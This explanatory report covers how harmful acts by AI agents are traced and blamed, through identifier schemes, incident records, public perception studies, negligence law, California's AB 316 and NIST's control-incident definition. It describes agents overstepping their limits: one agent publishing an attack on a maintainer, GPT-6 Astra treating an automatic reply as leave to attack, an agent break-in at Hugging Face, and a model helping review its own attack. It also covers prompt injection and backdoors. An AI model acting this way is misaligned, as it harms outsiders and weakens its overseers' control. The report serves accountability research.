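Account tracing begins after a harmful act, whereas identifier schemes link an agent to someone in advance, as a number plate links a car to its owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each running copy of an agent its own ID. The ID could carry a link to a person or company and certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use and how much autonomy it has.

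Existing identifiers only partly help trace an agent to the account that ran it. A login token can connect an agent to an account on one service, but it cannot link the agent's conduct across services or connect a helper agent to the agent that started it. IP addresses change, and several users can share one.

A certificate could help identify the cause of a breach, because it would record a claim about the agent's configuration before anything went wrong. Its value would depend on whoever checked the claim. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

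China is building agent identifiers into national standards. *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (News, 2026) reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation released a standard for connecting agents across platforms. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including identity codes and identity management, and that agents serving key industries have received more than 2,000 codes. The owners of those agents were presumably willing to identify them.

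*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that would hide an operator's name from websites and other businesses. The Ministry of Public Security would know each person's identity but not which agents were theirs, while the State Information Center would know only which pseudonym each agent belonged to. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority would have to compel both bodies to share what they know. Staff of the State Information Center and other organisations involved in the system helped write the paper, but the paper is frank about the system's main weakness. The separation is organisational, so no technical barrier prevents a state that can compel both bodies from identifying operators.

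Under this system, an agent signs its calls to services that require accountability. The signature links the act to the agent, and the two bodies' records link the agent to a legal person. Services that don't require accountability may accept unsigned calls, which leave no such link. He and colleagues concede that the person on record may not be the one responsible, because somebody can register an agent in a front man's name.

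*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for tiered registration of AI agents, modelled on company law. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier also records its function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy, and offers deployers legal protection to encourage them to register. An investigator could compare those entries with what the agent was able to do.

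Unlike account tracing, registration can cover agents whose operators run their own models, and it does not require searching customers' conversations. But it works only for registered agents, and MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted to stay anonymous, would have had little reason to register it. Platforms could turn away unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and Moltbook's attempt to tell agents from people was unreliable. IDs can also be stolen, and linking them to real names can put operators in danger or discourage whistleblowers.

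An identifier is weaker evidence of why an agent acted than a host's log. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because a model's output varies. Version tags also do not identify individual agents, because agents from the same release can share one (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). A shared tag can still help establish cause. If agents with the same tag but unrelated operators all began harassing maintainers, investigators would have reason to suspect the release rather than any one operator.

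A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

### Records that would settle the cause

Once investigators know whose agent it was, they still need records that show why it acted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, document every change to the system, and keep details of the tools involved. The table below adapts their list to the competing explanations for a norm breach and adds the persona file's history, the agent's memory and any approvals.

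| Record | Explanation it can separate | From |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A disposition of that model | An effect of the configuration, once investigators rerun the setup with several models |
| System prompt as the model received it, with the framework version | Instructions the operator wrote | Defaults the operator never changed |
| Dated versions of the persona file | A character the operator set at the start | One that later edits produced |
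| Memory at the time of the act | A disposition of the model | A stored note that could mislead other models too |
| Operator's messages, with what triggered each run | An order to commit the act | A general task or a timed prompt |
| Pages, emails and comments the agent read | The operator's instructions | A stranger's injected instructions |
| Tool calls and their results | An act by the agent | A post that a person made by hand from its account |
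| Permissions, and how the agent obtained them | Access the operator granted | Access the agent took for itself |
| Approvals, with the time and approver | An act that somebody approved beforehand | An act that nobody reviewed |

The operator's messages and the approvals matter most for deciding whether a person directed the act. Chan and colleagues suggest that a system for reviewing an agent's actions could record that a user explicitly approved an action that later harmed somebody. The record must also show whether a person or a program gave the approval, because in AISI's September tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission to attack.

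Investigators who rerun the agent to separate the model's contribution from the configuration's also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the model and, in severe cases, to the code around it.

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the model's written reasoning, because they think it helps identify every type of cause they list. Given the replays of Mythos 5, it is safer to treat this reasoning as a source of hypotheses about motive than as proof of it.

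An operator could change or delete many of these records before handing them over. Investigators could check the prompts and files against the host's log, but the host may not have a copy of the approvals or the operator's manual edits. Tampering would be easier to detect if a program outside the operator's control saved a copy of each record whenever it changed.

Many of these records contain personal information. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and letting investigators request the complete versions. They note that no secure system existed for sharing such material between organisations, and that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from documenting incidents. Where no regulation requires these records, investigators depend on developers and deployers to keep and share them voluntarily.

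They also recommend keeping logs for longer when an incident needs further investigation, or when an agent has access to something as sensitive as a user's shopping accounts. Somebody has to request the extension before the normal period ends. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward six days after the attack, so a host that kept logs for 30 days should still have had records of the relevant calls, though an investigator would first have had to find out which hosts to ask.

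## How onlookers and the law assign blame

Most people who judge an agent's conduct assign blame without any of the records an investigator would want. A court may also have to decide who pays before anyone has established exactly why the agent acted as it did.

### Whom people blame

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 adults who were not AI experts. They varied in occupation, education and politics, although conservatives were less likely to take part. After answering some general questions, each read seven invented ChatGPT conversations in which the AI did something wrong.

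| What the AI did | Called it bad (of 28) | What else affected the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Demoralised a user who wanted a confidence boost | 16 | Some said nobody should use an AI as a therapist |
| Won a suspicious coin-toss game for a charity donation | 20 | The user was silly to gamble; programmers wanted money |
| Sent military advice over its user's head to superiors | 20 | The organisation's protocols, and what the user had said before |
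| Revealed that it used old chats to raise profits | 6 | The user should have known |
| Urged a user to write an illogical paper | 25 | Users and programmers got less blame than in any other scenario |
| Locked a worker out of leisure functions for 48 hours | 21 | Whether the worker or a manager had asked for it |
| Invented tourist attractions in Hawaii | 15 | The user seemed to know they were invented |

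Across the scenarios, interviewees blamed the user for writing a poor prompt, continuing to argue, or not switching to another AI. Those who knew the technology well were especially likely to fault the prompt. Others blamed the programmer, reasoning that anything an AI does comes from whoever built it. Before they saw the scenarios, 17 interviewees had already mentioned people misusing AI, which one called "a people problem".

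The lockout scenario comes closest to the disputes about agents. Seven interviewees gave mixed answers, and most said they needed to know about operator direction before they judged the AI, specifically whether the worker had requested the lockout or a manager had approved it.

Blame was an incidental finding, and Banks does not say how many interviewees blamed each party. In these conversations the user was usually also the victim, so "just walk away" was a plausible criticism. That criticism makes no sense for Scott Shambaugh, who never used MJ Rathbun and could not switch it off.

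Banks also reviews earlier experiments, several of which found that people blamed an AI more than they blamed a human for similar conduct. Sullivan and Wamba (2022) found that people who thought an AI had harmed someone intentionally could blame both the AI and its developer. Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a mind. If that holds for agents, an agent that writes indignantly about its mistreatment may shift blame away from its operator through its style alone.

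Banks did not vary how autonomous the AI was or what anyone had told it to do. An experiment could test how much an order changes people's judgements by describing the same attack post to several groups and changing only whether the operator ordered it, wrote a combative persona file or left the defaults alone. Neither kind of study can show what caused an act such as the attack on Shambaugh, because onlookers' judgements are not evidence of its cause.

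### What a court would need to know

Negligence is the most likely basis for a civil claim when an agent causes harm without being told to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the harm, but does not have to show that anyone ordered the act.

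Evidence about precautions is mostly about configuration. A court would want to know whether the operator had read the persona file, had seen the agent behave badly before, or had removed an approval step. MJ Rathbun's operator admitted replying "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported comments. That reply is weak evidence that the operator ordered the attack, but it could matter a great deal in a negligence claim.

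Experiments that change one part at a time could help a court decide whether a precaution was worth taking. Some American courts use a rule of thumb from Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that, in the example with two models and invented rates, an attack does $5,000 of harm and replacing the combative file costs the operator $50 of time. With model A, the default file cuts the chance of an attack at each rejection from 12% to 1%, which saves an expected $550. With model B, it cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which saves an expected $25. If the agent will meet one rejection, keeping the combative file would be careless with model A but not with model B. Keeping it counts against an operator only if they could have known how the model reacts to such files, so a developer's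 published test results can affect the care an operator owes.

Negligence law also uses a narrower test of causation than asking what would have changed the outcome. A court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. MJ Rathbun's operator might have approved the post even if they had read it first, but that would probably not help them in court, because the court would consider what a careful reviewer would have done.

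Many crimes, by contrast, depend on the defendant's state of mind. Harassment offences often require an intention to harass, and computer-intrusion offences generally require intentional access without permission. A message ordering the act could decide such a case. Without one, prosecutors would need other evidence of intent, such as a persona file that someone wrote hoping the agent would attack people. The agent's written reasoning does not show what its operator intended.

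| Claim or charge | How much an order matters | Evidence likely to matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the operator | Little, since carelessness is enough | Autonomy settings, earlier warnings, approval steps |
| Negligence by the developer | Some, since an order may shift fault to the operator | Test results for the model, and what the developer did about them |
| Defamation | More if the victim is a public figure | Who knew the statements were false, and when |
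| A crime that requires intent | Often decisive | The operator's messages and approvals |

The defamation row depends on the victim because, in the United States, a private person generally must prove at least carelessness about the truth, while a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who never read a post can more easily deny knowing it was false.

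Civil and criminal cases also differ in their standard of proof. Civil claimants usually have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, while prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, which is too low for either standard. But he gave a combined 95% to the two explanations in which the operator was running a real agent. He could therefore sue the operator for carelessness without proving that the operator ordered the attack, although he would still have to prove the carelessness.

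The same distinction applies to the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood found that nobody directed the attack, which is strong evidence against a charge that somebody at OpenAI intended it. The finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it ran the agents with reduced safeguards and missed earlier warnings.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

When an agent acts unpredictably, it is harder to prove what a defendant should have foreseen. *AB 316 (Krell)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability and blameworthiness to such agents. California responded with a short law that took effect on 1 January 2026.

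The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to anyone sued over harm from an AI that they "developed, modified, or used", including someone who runs an agent as a hobby. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes the law as binding businesses, but the text is not limited to them.

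Under California's *AB 316*, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. According to the Senate floor analysis, senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affected. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

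If a case like Shambaugh's came under this law, the operator could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The operator could still argue that nobody would have expected a bug-fixing agent to attack a maintainer, or that the developer had trained a model with a tendency to retaliate. The developer could reply that the persona file caused the attack. Each argument needs evidence about the cause, so attribution would still be necessary under this law.

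A defendant cannot use "the agent did it by itself" as a defence, but can offer "I gave no such order, and the agent had never done anything like it" as evidence about foreseeability. The two may be hard to tell apart because they rest on the same facts. The law also does not make a defendant liable merely for running an agent, since the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground. Because the law is part of the Civil Code, it does not change what prosecutors must prove about intent.

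### The US definition of a control incident

According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that existing federal definitions of a security incident did not fit cases where an agent causes harm while using access its operator gave it.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that include such a category. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI, because an executive order had told agencies to make that substitution, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices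 are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

An SI control incident has three elements:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in control.

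National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident comes from the AI system itself, such as an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to outsiders. The practices treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

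Applying this definition requires some attribution, because an act is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary instructed it. An investigator needs the operator's messages and approvals to rule out the operator, and everything the agent read, including notes in its memory from earlier tasks, to rule out an adversary. If the agent acted on a note that an adversary planted a month earlier, the act was instructed, but an investigator who saw only that day's transcript would probably call it uninstructed.

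Several incidents are hard to classify as instructed or uninstructed. AISI's faulty prompt misled some agents but didn't direct them to deceive anyone, so their conduct still appears uninstructed. Some of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks followed an automatic reply that left the decision to the model. Those attacks were instructed only if leaving a decision to an agent counts as directing what it then does.

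MJ Rathbun's attack might not count as a control incident even if the agent acted entirely on its own, because the third element concerns limits that the operator set, and this operator had set very few. Someone could still argue that the attack breached the persona file's two prohibitions. But the more an operator permits, the fewer of an agent's actions can count as control incidents, even if they break the community's rules.

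Critics think the definition is hard to use in practice. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security products. The article argues that investigators often do not know an agent's intent during an incident and have only its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. The sponsor has a commercial interest, but the point about timing is sound. However, the organisation can stop the agent and revoke its credentials immediately and classify the incident later.

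TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the NIST practices are written for laboratories rather than for victims. It counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised conduct that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. A victim usually cannot tell whether an injected command redirected the agent, and must repair the same damage either way.

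Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for keeping the distinction because each cause needs a different investigation. It adds that incident reports should separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended. The practices would help preserve the necessary evidence. According to National Law Review, they include keeping tamper-resistant logs, copies of the model and records of actions that the system blocked. They also include having people verify the key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them. Using a different family would avoid METR's difficulty at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol helped review an attack it had taken part in.

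The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable design and deployment. If courts adopt that benchmark, an operator who ignored the practices would find it harder to defend against a negligence claim, whether or not the incident met the definition.

### Whether the exact cause matters

Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public. Someone who searches for his name finds the same accusations whether or not the operator ordered them, and in both cases a person chose to put the agent online. Writers who warn of "responsibility laundering" fear that people will use an agent's autonomy to avoid blame for conduct they made possible, and AB 316 reflects a similar concern.

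Requiring investigators to prove an attack's cause before anyone is held accountable would also create a practical problem, because an operator could then benefit from deleting transcripts or spreading the agent's work across several providers.

How to prevent the next breach depends on what caused the last one. Retraining a model can reduce unprompted attacks for everyone who uses it, but it may do little about an operator who orders an attack and can switch to a more compliant model. An approval step can stop a post that nobody ordered, but an operator who ordered the post will approve it. Fining one operator may deter others from giving such orders or being careless, but it does not fix a bad default that thousands of people have never read.

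Each argument is right, but for different decisions. A maintainer can ban an abusive account, and a victim can ask for a post to come down, without knowing why the agent acted as it did. A developer deciding whether to retrain its model needs to know why, and so does a court deciding whether to punish someone for malice or for carelessness.

Anthropic's incidents show what a company can miss if it stops at the first adequate explanation. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment. If it had stopped there, better isolation would have protected outsiders from its tests, but Mythos 5, which customers were using, would have kept its biased reasoning.
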